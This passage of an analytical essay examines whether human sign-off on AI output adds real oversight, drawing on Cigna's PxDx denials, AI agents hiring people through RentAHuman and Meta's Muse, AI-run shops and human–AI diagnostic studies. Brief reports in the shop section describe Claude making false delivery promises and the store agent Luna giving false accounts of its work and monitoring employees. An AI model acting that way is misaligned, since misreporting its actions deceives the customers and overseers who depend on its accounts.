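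Cigna estimated that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. If 10% of the 300,000 rejections were wrong, and patients with a wrong rejection appealed at the same rate as others, patients would appeal only 1,500 of the 30,000 wrong rejections. The signature made each rejection look like a doctor's judgement, which may have discouraged patients from appealing.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete" and told ProPublica it was incorrect to say its PxDx system let doctors reject claims without examining them. The company said the system is meant to speed up payment for routine screenings and affects only who pays, since the patient has already had the treatment.

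Patients sued Cigna in July 2023, and Judge Dale Drozd of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California let part of the case go ahead in his *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025). Some of the patients' insurance plans promised that a medical director would decide what was medically necessary, and California law allows only a licensed physician or a similarly qualified professional to deny care on those grounds. Cigna argued that its doctors did decide, because PxDx let them approve or deny each claim. Drozd wasn't persuaded, reasoning that a doctor who spends 1.2 seconds on a request can't even oversee the algorithm. Courthouse News quotes his view that letting the software decide as long as "a medical director pushes the button" violates the plain language of a plan.

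At that stage a judge has to assume that the patients' factual allegations are true, so he didn't find that Cigna had broken the law. He dismissed the patients' claims for the unpaid benefits because they hadn't identified the plan terms that entitled them to the money. Three of the patients couldn't challenge the use of PxDx, since Cigna had produced evidence that it never used the system on their claims. In its answer to the complaint, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm".

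Two named plaintiffs remained in the case in August 2026. By then Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, according to the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). The court had earlier set the trial for November 2027, more than four years after the first complaint. Even if a signature gives patients someone to sue, they can wait years for a verdict. A similar lawsuit is under way in Connecticut.

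Since January 2025, California law has barred health insurers from letting AI or other software deny care as medically unnecessary. A qualified professional must make that decision and consider the patient's own medical history and circumstances. This rule is better than one that requires only a doctor's name, because a doctor who denies care without opening the file clearly violates this one.

### When a signature means something

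California's rule specifies what the signer must look at. For a signature to mean that someone has taken responsibility for a decision, the signer also needs enough time to look at it, the authority to refuse, and the assurance that they won't be penalized for refusing. Similarly, American licensing rules allow an engineer to put a professional seal on a building's plans only after preparing them or closely supervising the work.

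Cigna's doctors lacked time and information. They didn't see the patients' records, and two former Cigna doctors told ProPublica that the claims sent to them for denial didn't even include the patient's gender. They had authority on paper, since Cigna told the court that they could approve or deny claims.

Whether the doctors could refuse without a penalty is less clear. ProPublica reported no case of Cigna punishing a doctor for opening files, but the company sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard of how many PxDx cases each had handled. Dopke cleared 121,000 claims in two months, while a doctor working full time and spending five minutes on each would have cleared about 4,000. Even without a threat from a manager, the doctors would have understood that the scorecard was meant to keep them working quickly.

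Someone who has the time and information to check AI output, and the freedom to reject it, may still approve it without reading it. An engineer with a free afternoon, access to all the logs and the authority to refuse can approve a bad billing schedule in two seconds. These conditions make it fair to blame the engineer for the poor check.

They also leave out earlier decisions. Walton (2026), in *The Decision No One Authored*, imagines a recruiter who reviews an AI's ranking of job applicants. She can override it, and the firm can name her as the person who signed off. The system ranks people by how closely they match the firm's past "high performers", but she never examined what that label meant. If the firm's old managers promoted people who worked late, the system may rank parents lower, and she won't find out why by reading each application carefully. Walton argues that a decision can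 be traced to someone who exercised no judgement over the standard behind it, and that blaming her then amounts to scapegoating.

His standard is demanding. Employees routinely apply rules they didn't write, and a recruiter can't reconsider what merit is for every applicant. It would be enough if someone with the authority to change the label examined it and answered for it, and the recruiter answered for how she applied it.

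In 2014 Cigna officials considered adding a test for nerve damage to the list. According to estimates in a presentation, this would lead to more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million. The presentation also included a warning of "a negative customer experience", but the officials added the test. They had time to think, had the figures and could have refused, so they were much better placed to answer for the denials than the doctors whose names went on the letters.

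## The argument that AI still needs people to act in the physical world

The doctors who signed Cigna's letters lent the company their names and licences. People can also be useful to an AI system without judging its output, because they have hands, can be physically present, and can speak to others who will listen. In *Meta Muse is People*, Siegler (2026) thinks that AI has improved but many real-world tasks will still need humans in some capacity, at least until capable robots arrive.

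RentAHuman is a website where AI agents can hire people for errands. Its founders argue in *RentAHuman*, a page written for their startup investor, Y Combinator, that agents can code and spend money but can't pick up supplies or take photographs inside a shop. They expect AI to create demand for more human work. They would profit if they were right, but nobody disputes that an LLM can't do these errands by itself.

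### Physical, legal and social presence

The word "presence" covers three needs. Physical presence means doing something with a body, such as changing the fan in an overheating server. An AI system needs a person for this only until a machine can do the job at a reasonable price.

Legal presence means performing an act that the law reserves for someone who can hold rights and duties. For example, a chatbot can't witness a will, even if it drafted it. The law accepts a company in place of a human for some acts, such as signing a lease or employing a shop assistant. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026) recalls the legal scholar Meir Dan-Cohen's 1986 argument that a company doesn't legally need any human inside it. In practice, it usually needs at least one. Delaware, for example, where many large American companies are registered, requires every corporate director to be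 human.

Social presence is valuable because other people want a human there. Some customers would prefer a barista even if a machine served coffee just as well. A better machine wouldn't change that, because their preference doesn't depend on the quality of the coffee.

The formula for V leaves out what these people contribute. For an errand, a better formula is

W = (1 − p)·B − p·(1 − d)·H − w

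Here W is the value of sending someone, p is the chance that the instruction is wrong, and d is the share of wrong instructions that the person refuses. B is the benefit of carrying out a correct instruction, H is the harm from carrying out a wrong one, and w is the person's pay. For simplicity, the formula assumes that nobody refuses a correct instruction.

Suppose an errand is worth $60 and pays $20, and 5% of instructions are wrong. If each wrong instruction causes $100 of damage, someone who obeys every instruction still adds an average of $57 − $5 − $20 = $32 per errand. If each causes $1,000 of damage, the average falls to −$13, and the person would have to refuse about a quarter of the wrong instructions to break even.

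Someone who carries out an AI's instructions without thinking about them is also a relay, even though they do something the AI can't. A wrong action may be harder to undo than a bad message. A manager can ignore a wrong diagnosis, but if a chatbot names the wrong server and a technician unplugs it without looking at the label, a payroll run may stop halfway through.

### Meta's human callers

In September 2026 Meta launched Muse, an AI agent that sends emails, shops and books travel for its user. Meta soon let Muse phone American businesses for errands such as booking a haircut, but some businesses didn't cooperate. *Meta testing a 'human concierge' for its new personal AI agent, Muse* (Paul, 2026), a Reuters report, quotes an employee whose insurance company kept hanging up on Muse "when they hear it is AI".

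Meta then let Muse hand calls to human contractors, and turned the feature on for half of its employees. A vice president wrote internally that some tests suggested human callers could raise the success rate to between 95% and 98%. She said only that the AI's own rate was lower, so the size of the improvement is unclear. Some of it probably came from skill and some from having a human voice. Muse could sometimes complete a call without a human caller. *Meta Tests Muse AI Agent Calls That Are Actually Made By Humans* (Koebler, 2026) quotes a Meta researcher who said that Muse had worked through a phone menu, waited on hold and resolved his problem with a customer service agent.

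The test had other problems. One tester learned only after the call that a person had made it, and worried about what they had told Muse believing that only an AI would see it. Another employee, who had asked Muse to negotiate his internet bill, read in the transcript that the contractor had made a racist reference. Meta apologised to him, said the contractor would not work on its projects again, and temporarily withdrew the feature. Its spokesman said that employees' response had been "overwhelmingly positive" and that any public version would come with proper disclosures.

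A contractor who conducts the whole conversation could notice an abusive request or a haircut booked for three in the morning, but subtler errors would be harder to spot. If a user asks to pause an insurance policy and Muse's instruction to the caller is to cancel it, the instruction is still clear and plausible. The caller would need to see the user's original message to catch the mistake, but Meta's employees were already worried about how much the callers might see. Asking the user to confirm any cancellation before the call would catch this mistake without showing the caller anything more.

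Companies have hidden people behind AI products before. Paul recalls M, an assistant Facebook tested about a decade earlier, in which people reportedly did around 70% of the tasks. TechSpot's *Meta's Muse AI used human contractors for some calls* (2026) adds the shopping app Nate, where workers in the Philippines and Romania often made the supposedly automatic purchases. This is the reverse of humanwashing, because the person does have an effect and the company prefers not to mention it.

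### Errands on RentAHuman

RentAHuman opened in February 2026. Its software lets an AI agent search for people by skill, place and price, post a task, and pay when someone has done it. RentAHuman advertises more than 787,000 profiles, but a profile takes little effort to create and doesn't show that the person has done any work. The founders reported that after two weeks it had 500,000 users and $20,000 in monthly revenue, or four cents per user.

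Independent counts also suggest that few people were getting jobs. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected the 303 listings visible on 20 February. Requesters had marked 37 of them as completed, but 35 of those showed no filled positions. One of the researchers followed an Instagram page as a listing asked and sent a screenshot, but nobody accepted his application or paid him.

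YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, examined 779 task listings from 31 May. All but one came from RentAHuman, where AI can hire people to act in the physical world, yet slightly under half were for physical tasks. Requesters had already cancelled 404 of the 779 listings, and the data don't show whether anyone did the work in the rest.

It is also unclear how often the client is an AI. Of YeckehZaare's listings, 676 were labeled "human" and only 72 named an agent or bot. But Mehta and Deshkumar found that about a third of the February listings came through channels meant for software, and nearly all of those were also labeled "human". People can use these channels too, so neither figure shows how often the client is an AI. In *Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026), the site's founder, Alexander Liteplo, says that most listings come from humans who run or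 use agents.

Some people have done jobs through the site. In October, a Hungarian artist paid someone $70 to stand in a square in Budapest for two hours with a sign that read "An AI hired me for this job." In Porto, someone earned €9 for walking slowly in circles outside the city hall for ten minutes and filming it. The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing* describes a job that the WIRED reporter Reece Rogers tried to do. He took a taxi to collect flyers he would be paid 50 cents each to put up, had to change destination on the way, and then heard that the flyers weren't ready.

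The person in Porto could see that walking in circles was harmless, but the listing didn't explain what the video was for. This is a general problem with the site, where workers see the task but not its purpose. One February listing was for someone to find and approach a named stranger in San Francisco, which gives a worker an obvious reason to hesitate. An automated system posted a series of other listings for people to phone a public library and report the answers, which went straight back to software. It is harder for a worker to object to a task like that.

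A requester can also split a harmful plan into errands that each look harmless. One person photographs the entrance to an office, another phones to ask when a certain employee finishes work, and a third waits outside with a letter. None of them could tell from their own errand that they were helping a stalker. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of research on AI agents, therefore argues that filters on such sites must assess combinations of tasks. It also lists liability for an agent's unlawful or dangerous instructions as an open question.

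Some requesters want a worker's legal identity more than their labour. Identity proof appeared in 31% of the May listings. In February, a few requesters offered three to five dollars in cryptocurrency to people who would register with financial platforms through referral links and pass the identity checks. Because these checks are meant to establish who is behind an account, a worker who passes one on somebody else's instructions may be held responsible for the account.

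A worker can refuse a job but then goes unpaid, because the site releases payment only after the requester approves proof of the work. When Rogers hesitated over a $110 job delivering flowers and marketing material to Anthropic, the agent requesting it sent him ten messages in 24 hours.

### Shops that an AI manages

In 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents in real businesses, had Claude run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. In the experiment, called Project Vend, Claude controlled stock and prices, while people from Andon Labs refilled the fridge for an hourly fee. Claude sold metal cubes at a loss. It also told customers that it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie, and staff had to point out that it couldn't. In a later version at The Wall Street Journal, the agent was easy to manipulate, according to Retail Customer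 Experience's *Andon launches AI-run store in San Francisco* (2026).

In April 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a San Francisco shop managed by an AI named Luna. Luna posted job advertisements, interviewed applicants by phone and hired two full-time workers. Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026) describes them greeting customers, restocking the shelves and making the place feel human, so they provide both physical and social presence. Andon Labs provides the legal presence. Blooloop's *Andon Market* reports that the company signed the three-year lease, and Fortune reports that it formally employs the staff and guarantees their pay.

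The OECD entry *AI Store Manager Lies, Surveils Workers, and Makes Erroneous Decisions* (2026) reports that Luna gave false accounts of what it had done, monitored employees and tried to hire someone in Afghanistan because of a system error. An AI wrote the entry's summary, so the details deserve some caution.

A café in Stockholm run by an agent called Mona gives the clearest example of staff noticing bad instructions. According to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026), Mona had arranged the electricity contract, food permits and bakery orders, and often messaged the baristas outside working hours. Andon Labs, in a passage quoted by Willison, describes how Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove. When the baristas objected, Mona suggested using the high-speed oven, and they explained that the eggs would probably explode. Mona also bought 22.5 kg of canned tomatoes for fresh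 sandwiches. The baristas displayed the strangest purchases to customers on a shelf they called the "Hall of Shame".

These baristas did more than physical work for Mona. They knew the kitchen, could see the eggs and had someone to tell, so they could refuse to cook them. But the eggs had already arrived, and the staff would have needed to see orders in advance to prevent the waste. The workers in San Francisco also have guaranteed pay, so unlike someone on RentAHuman, they can question an instruction without losing the day's wages.

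None of this shows that such shops can cover their costs. Euronews (2026) reports that many customers come to the café to see the experiment. *On Running a Real Business*, a piece in Luna's voice on Andon Market's own website, says that "the novelty brings people in once".

### Robots and automated laboratories

Machines are already taking over some of the physical work. In February 2026 OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, a biotechnology company, reported connecting GPT-5 to a laboratory where robots run experiments. They wanted to make a protein more cheaply, using the working parts of cells instead of living cells. The model proposed mixtures of ingredients, the robots tested them, and the model used the results to choose the next batch. After more than 36,000 mixtures, the cost per gram was 40% below the previous best.

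At two minutes per mixture, a technician would have needed 1,200 hours, or 30 full working weeks, to prepare them by hand. A technician who only followed the model's recipes would have added little else, so the robots did the job of a person who only passes on AI output. People still handled the reagents, however, and the result covers one protein. A laboratory is also unusually easy for robots, much easier than an office cupboard full of cables, because the containers are all the same shape and stay where the last machine put them.

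Robotics companies are trying to automate physical work too. *Robotics companies pay people to film themselves doing dishes and chores* (Komando, 2026) explains that robots can't learn hand movements from the internet, so companies buy footage of people doing housework. RentAHuman's founders also offer to supply such footage. Some of the physical work people are now hired to do therefore produces training data that could reduce the need for them later, though how soon depends on how well robots learn from it.

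The need for people to carry parcels, change fans and prepare samples is technical, and it should shrink as robots improve and get cheaper. Legal needs last until lawmakers or regulators change or waive the rules, as Utah did when it let Doctronic's AI renew prescriptions. But a legal need may support very few jobs, since one human director can satisfy Delaware's rule for a company that runs a thousand agents.

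Some people's preference for talking to humans could also last, and rules such as the EU's AI Act help them act on it. The Act generally requires AI systems that talk to people to make clear that they are AI, so a receptionist who dislikes talking to machines can hang up. This protects work like the Meta contractors' only while a human answers the phone, because an insurer that used its own AI to take calls would have little reason to hang up on Muse.

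## Do people who check AI output catch its errors?

A person who checks AI output adds value only if they correct more of the AI's errors than they introduce. This differs from calling an insurer that hangs up on AIs, where being human is often enough, whatever the caller knows about the errand. Few experiments separately measure how often checkers correct errors and how often they introduce them. Most report only how often the person and the AI together get the right answer, and whether that looks good depends on what the researchers compare it with.

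### Better than the person, or better than both

Say a shop receives 100 complaints and has to decide which are valid. An employee working alone judges 70 correctly, and an AI working alone judges 85. When the employee sees the AI's verdict before deciding, they judge 80 correctly. That is 10 more than the employee alone, but 5 fewer than the AI alone. The company that sells the AI could truthfully advertise the gain, and someone who wants to remove the checker could cite the loss.

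California law requires a human decision when a health insurer denies care, so the insurer mainly needs to know whether the AI improves its doctors' decisions. A company that is free to use the AI alone also needs to know whether its staff improve the AI's output. The formula for V measures that improvement, because its baseline is unchecked AI output.

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment by Ángel Cabrera and colleagues that produced both kinds of result. Participants saw an AI's prediction and then made their own decision. Each task used the same interface and an equally accurate AI.

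| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI | Change from the person alone | Change from the better of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | +14 points | −4 points |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | +9 points | +9 points |

Vaccaro and her co-authors suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to overrule the AI. People did little better than chance at spotting fake reviews, so they had little basis for deciding which of the AI's verdicts to reject.

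Participants could have caught some of the AI's errors on hotel reviews even though they ended up less accurate than the AI. The AI was wrong about 27% of the reviews. If participants corrected 30% of those errors, they must also have changed about 17% of its right answers to wrong ones, since their final accuracy was 69%. Someone watching them work could have seen them catch many mistakes and wrongly concluded that the check was worthwhile.

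### What experiments found up to 2023

Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 comparisons from 106 experiments, reported in 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. To combine studies that scored performance in different ways, the researchers expressed differences in standard deviations, using a measure called Hedges' g.

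People with AI did better than people alone, with a medium to large effect size of 0.64. But they did worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better. That effect was small (−0.23, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.39 to −0.07), but chance is unlikely to explain it.

The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI were better at the task. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46. When the AI outperformed people, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 compared with using the AI alone. In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as a checker does. The 0.54 drop is therefore fairly direct evidence against employing checkers who are worse at the task than the model.

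The type of task mattered too. In decision tasks, where participants chose from fixed options, people and AI together did 0.27 worse than the better of the two alone. In creation tasks, such as writing a text or making an image, they did 0.19 better. Only 34 of the 370 comparisons involved creation, so that gain could be due to chance, although the difference between the two kinds of task probably isn't. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that in creation tasks people contribute the idea or knowledge while the AI fills in the routine parts. If so, the engineer with the crashing invoicing service may add more by telling the chatbot about the two o'clock export than by approving its finished diagnosis.

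Better models may lead to poorer outcomes, as Wilson and colleagues infer from these results, but the results don't imply it. If the shop's AI improved from 85 correct decisions to 95, the employee using it might improve from 80 to 88. Customers would get better decisions than before, even though keeping the employee would now mean 7 fewer correct decisions than using the AI alone, up from 5.

The results also varied widely between experiments, so the average is a poor guide to any particular check. Most of the experiments predate the widespread use of chatbots. Participants also had little chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the same 74 papers and found that a typical study had one session, no practice and about 30 cases. Only ten papers included conditions in which participants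 found out whether their answers were right.

With that feedback, combinations tended to do slightly better than the better of the two alone, by 0.12. Without it, they tended to do worse, by 0.17, though neither figure is clearly different from zero. The gap was wider in studies where the AI explained its answers, with combinations doing better by 0.30 with feedback and worse by 0.31 without it. An explanation may make a wrong answer more persuasive to someone who never learns it was wrong.

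None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so something else about those ten papers could explain the difference. But Berger and colleagues give a good reason not to treat the 2024 averages as a limit on what checkers can do. They also support the complaint that loan reviewers rarely find out which of their decisions were wrong, a problem an employer could fix without changing the model.

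### Doctors with a chatbot

Medicine has some of the best trials of people working with LLMs, because researchers can test doctors on cases with known diagnoses. For *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh, Gallo and colleagues recruited 50 American doctors in late 2023 and randomly gave half of them access to GPT-4 alongside their usual reference sources. The other half had only the usual sources. Each doctor had an hour to work through up to six cases based on real patients. Graders who didn't know which doctors had GPT-4 scored the diagnoses each doctor considered, the evidence for and against each diagnosis, the final choice and the proposed next steps.

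The doctors' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92% on the same cases. The doctors with GPT-4 took about nine minutes per case, slightly less than the others, but that difference could also be chance.

The doctors never saw the AI answers that scored 92%, so the trial didn't test whether doctors can check an AI's answers. Those with access to the chatbot typed their own questions, and 16 of these 25 doctors had never used an LLM or did so less than once a month. The researchers, by contrast, had refined their prompt over several rounds. Some of the 16-point gap may therefore come from the doctors' worse questions rather than bad judgement about the answers.

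Goh and colleagues warn against using their results to justify diagnosis without a doctor. Clinicians had already examined the patients and written up the relevant facts, which is a large part of diagnosis. The figure for GPT-4 alone also comes from only three runs through the six cases.

A later trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, randomly assigned 92 doctors to decide what to do for patients in five cases, with or without GPT-4. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher but took about two minutes longer per case, according to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a review of such studies. A hospital would have to weigh the better plans against the extra time, which matters more to a doctor with 30 patients to see than to a volunteer in a study.

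A 2025 trial in Pakistan came closer to testing how well doctors check AI output. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports on 44 doctors who diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. They could consult or ignore recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. All of them had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Half received error-free recommendations. For the other half, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

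The doctors given error-free advice scored 84.9% for their reasoning and put the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 73.3% and 76.1% for those given flawed advice. About 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, so about 30% of the doctors given flawed advice may not have seen the errors.

Those averages include the three cases in which the second group's advice was sound. If that group did as well on these as the first group, it put the right diagnosis first in about 62% of the cases with a planted error. This is a rough estimate of d, the share of wrong outputs that a checker corrects. Doctors with error-free advice still put a wrong diagnosis first in 9.5% of cases, which is a rough estimate of f, the rate of false corrections. Some of these doctors hadn't consulted the advice, but the result for a patient would be the same.

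At these two rates, and if both kinds of error are equally harmful, the doctors would improve on the AI's first diagnosis only when the AI is wrong more than about 13% of the time. Below that, they would introduce more errors than they corrected. This estimate comes from only 22 doctors in each group. The true threshold may be higher, because the researchers chose which cases to plant errors in, whereas an AI's natural errors probably occur more often in cases that doctors also find difficult.

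The trial had no group without AI, so we can't tell whether flawed advice left doctors worse off than no advice. Errors in half of the cases are also far more than a useful product would make. A doctor who has just spotted two bad recommendations may check the third more carefully than one who has seen 200 good ones. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, reviewed the medical evidence and found a similar pattern in mammography, where readers' accuracy fell sharply when the AI's suggestions were wrong. He considers the evidence of harm limited because it comes from single studies or weak designs.

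The results look better when the doctor and the AI don't see each other's answers. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses of over 2,100 written cases. Groups that combined human and AI diagnoses were more accurate than doctors or AI systems alone, because doctors and AI made different errors that partly cancelled out.

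Suppose a doctor and an AI are each wrong about 20% of cases, and their errors are unrelated. They will both be wrong in only 4% of cases. In another 32%, exactly one of them will be wrong, so their answers will differ and the hospital will know to look again. The hospital loses that warning if the doctor sees the AI's answer first and adopts it. But to keep the warning, the doctor has to diagnose every case in full, so the AI saves no work.

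### Planted errors outside medicine

Few experiments have planted errors in AI-written code or text and counted how many of them people find. The closest recent test is Anthropic's experiment with Claude Code, in which testers failed to block most of the dangerous commands. But a tester approving a command has a few seconds to look at one line, while someone reviewing a document or program has more time and much more material.

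People can also miss planted errors in long documents. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (2026) cites an earlier experiment at a machine learning conference in which only one of 79 human reviews identified a flaw that the experimenters had inserted into a paper. GPT-4 could identify some flaws of this kind. The experiment concerned research papers rather than AI output, and reviewers also have to judge a paper's importance and originality. Still, these reviewers were specialists whose job included finding such flaws, so the result is discouraging for companies that expect busy employees to find errors in long AI reports.

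*(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) introduces a benchmark of past changes to real programs, each containing a bug that a person later confirmed. An AI agent examines the program as it was at the time and writes a review, listing its most serious findings first. In the first five comments of its reviews, the best agent, running on Claude Opus 5, identified 79.6% of the bugs that people had caught before the change went into the main program and 64.2% of those that people found only afterwards.

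The second figure is more impressive, because those bugs had got past any human review that took place. The researchers still conclude that people should stay involved, because the agent missed more than 20% of the bugs. The bugs caught before merging support this conclusion, because people found the ones the agent missed.

If human reviewers caught 50 of 100 bugs, the agent would, at the measured rates, find about 40 of those 50 and 32 of the 50 they missed, or 72 in all. Together, the reviewers and the agent would find 82. Adding the agent to the reviewers would therefore catch 32 more bugs, and adding the reviewers to the agent would catch 10 more. Those ten could still justify a reviewer's salary if one of them was serious, such as a bug that would have billed every customer twice. This calculation is rough, because the equal split is invented and false alarms and bugs that nobody has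 found yet are left out.

The bugs that people find and AI misses may also be of a particular kind. The agents had more trouble with bugs that required reasoning about distant parts of a program. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) tested AI systems that review AI output and found a similar weakness. A reviewer in a fresh session, without the conversation that produced the output, found 48% of factual errors but only 13% of contextual ones. No method tested found more than 18% of the contextual errors. An engineer who remembers why a large customer wanted the invoicing export to run twice might catch such an error at once, but one who has never heard of the customer would not have that advantage over the AI.

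### Checking only where a person is likely to help

A company can avoid many false corrections through selective review, in which people check only the work they are likely to improve. The company works out V in the value formula for each case and sends a person only the cases where V is positive.

The earlier checker catches 60% of wrong answers, spoils 2% of right ones and costs $20 per check, and each wrong answer costs the company $1,000. Suppose that of every 100 outputs, 90 are routine and have a 1% chance of being wrong, while 10 are unusual and have a 30% chance. Checking all 100 would lose the company about $1,580. Checking only the unusual ones would gain it $1,460, but the company has to be able to tell which outputs are unusual.

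Sweden's MASAI trial tested this kind of allocation in breast cancer screening, using an AI that reads X-ray images and isn't an LLM. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the final results. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read every scan, which is standard in Europe. In the other group, the AI gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The AI also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

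*Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that about 90% of scans went to a single radiologist. With two readings for each of the rest, 100 scans would need 110 readings instead of 200. That 45% reduction is close to the 44% the trial reported.

Despite the smaller workload, screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it. Interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings in women whose last scan had seemed clear, occurred in 1.55 per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the control group. That is a 12% reduction, as headlines reported, but the confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The trial therefore shows that interval cancers didn't rise by as much as 20%, the limit the researchers had set in advance, but not that they fell. Stronger evidence comes from the share of cancers that screening detected,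 which was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without. Screening was equally good in both groups at clearing women who didn't have cancer.

MASAI is good evidence that people can check less and still do better, at least with a well-tested AI and a narrow task. It doesn't show how much of the benefit came from allocating the readings, because the radiologists also saw the AI's marks. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) lists other limits, including the use of only one AI system and one type of X-ray machine, and radiologists who were fairly experienced. None of the published analyses measured deaths from breast cancer, or how many of the extra cancers detected would never have caused harm.

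The trial also had no group in which the AI worked alone, so it isn't evidence for or against replacing radiologists with AI. Jessie Gommers told ecancer that the trial "does not support replacing healthcare professionals with AI", since at least one radiologist read every scan.

Another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, did include AI alone. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that the AI with one radiologist found about 4% more cancers than two radiologists, while the AI alone found about 2% fewer. By those figures, adding a radiologist to the AI raised detection by around 6%. The AI alone still met the trial's standard for being no worse than two radiologists, so a country with very few radiologists might reasonably accept the lower detection rate.

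A Spanish trial tested an arrangement in between. *AI-based triage and decision support in mammography and digital tomosynthesis* (2026) describes how 31,301 women had their scans assessed in two ways. Two radiologists read every scan as usual. In parallel, an AI cleared the scans it rated low-risk without any human reading, and radiologists read the rest twice with its help. The AI strategy cut the radiologists' workload by 63.6% and found 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women instead of 6.3. But it called back 14.8% more women for further tests, which failed the trial's standard for recalls. The remaining radiologists didn't prevent these extra recalls, so a hospital that adopts such a system needs to watch for false alarms as well as missed cancers.

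### Choosing which questions to ask a person

These screening systems determine how many people look at a case. Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, ask instead which parts of a case a person should judge. They apply their method to peer review, where an LLM can score a paper on ten aspects, such as clarity and originality, and a human reviewer has time for only a few.

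In its simplest form, their rule gives each aspect a value:

value of asking a person = b² × U

U is the variation in human scores that the AI's scores can't predict, and b measures how strongly that variation is related to the final result. The rule chooses the aspects with the highest values.

Suppose the AI always scores clarity two points higher than people do. Anyone can correct this by subtracting two, so U is zero and there is no reason to ask a person about clarity. Now suppose the AI gives nearly every paper a 6 for originality, while human scores vary widely. If U is 4 and b is 0.5, the value is 0.25 × 4 = 1, and originality is worth a reviewer's time. However much people and the AI disagree, a check is justified only if the person knows something that can't be worked out from the AI's answer and that matters to the decision.

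Tan and colleagues tested the rule on 3,408 papers submitted to a machine learning conference in 2019 and 2021, by predicting the average score reviewers gave each paper on a ten-point scale. When GPT-5-mini was asked directly for a score, it was off by about 1.87 points on average, and it would have accepted 2,166 of the 2,246 papers that the conference rejected. A statistical model that used only GPT-5-mini's scores on the ten aspects was off by 0.70 points, and one that used human judgements on all ten was off by 0.48. A model that combined the AI's scores with human judgements on three aspects did as well as the one that used all ten human judgements.

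When choosing three aspects, the rule picked the same ones for every paper: whether the evidence supports the claims, how original the work is and how much it matters. A conference could have used that list without any calculation, but some plausible alternatives did considerably worse, including asking people about the aspects where they seemed most likely to disagree with the AI.

The test used old reviews, and an LLM extracted the human judgements from them. No reviewer changed how they worked, so the test can't show whether reviewers would save time, and Tan and colleagues don't claim that they would. The test also treats the reviewers' average score as the right answer. If all the reviewers missed a planted flaw, as nearly all the reviewers at the other conference did, a perfect prediction of their scores wouldn't reflect the flaw either.

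The rule has another weakness that matters outside peer review. It never selected ethics for a person to judge, because under 4% of reviews mentioned ethics and human scores on it barely varied. For the same reason, a similar rule might never send a doctor the question of whether a patient on blood thinners has a new stomach ulcer. Tan and colleagues recommend that organisations decide in advance which aspects a person must always judge, and have people fully review a random sample of cases. In their data, reserving one extra question for ethics made almost no difference to prediction accuracy.

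### A trial that would settle it

A company could test whether its own checkers are worthwhile by recording what they do to real output from a current model. It would keep each original answer, any changes the checker made and the time the check took. Experts would later determine the right answer without knowing who had produced which version. The company could then calculate the model's error rate, the share of errors the checkers caught, how often they made a right answer wrong, and the labor cost of checking. The original answers would show how the AI performs alone, so no separate AI-only group would be needed. To test selective review, the company could randomly assign some checkers to see every output and others to see only the doubtful ones.

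The trial would need a lot of output if errors are rare. If the model is wrong 2% of the time, 5,000 checked answers contain about 100 errors. If people caught 60% of those, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 50% to 70%, which is precise enough for many decisions. The same trial would measure a false correction rate of 2% to within about 0.4 percentage points. Establishing the right answer 5,000 times would probably take more work than the checking. A software company could reduce that work by waiting for users to report bugs, but it would miss the bugs that nobody reports.

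Studies also have to test checkers under ordinary working conditions. A checker who knows that researchers are watching, or who has one case to study instead of the usual 40, may catch errors they would normally miss. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised studies of LLMs in diagnosis used written cases or structured tasks, not support during a live consultation. Where using the AI alone could hurt someone, researchers can assess the same cases both ways in parallel, as the Spanish screening trial did.

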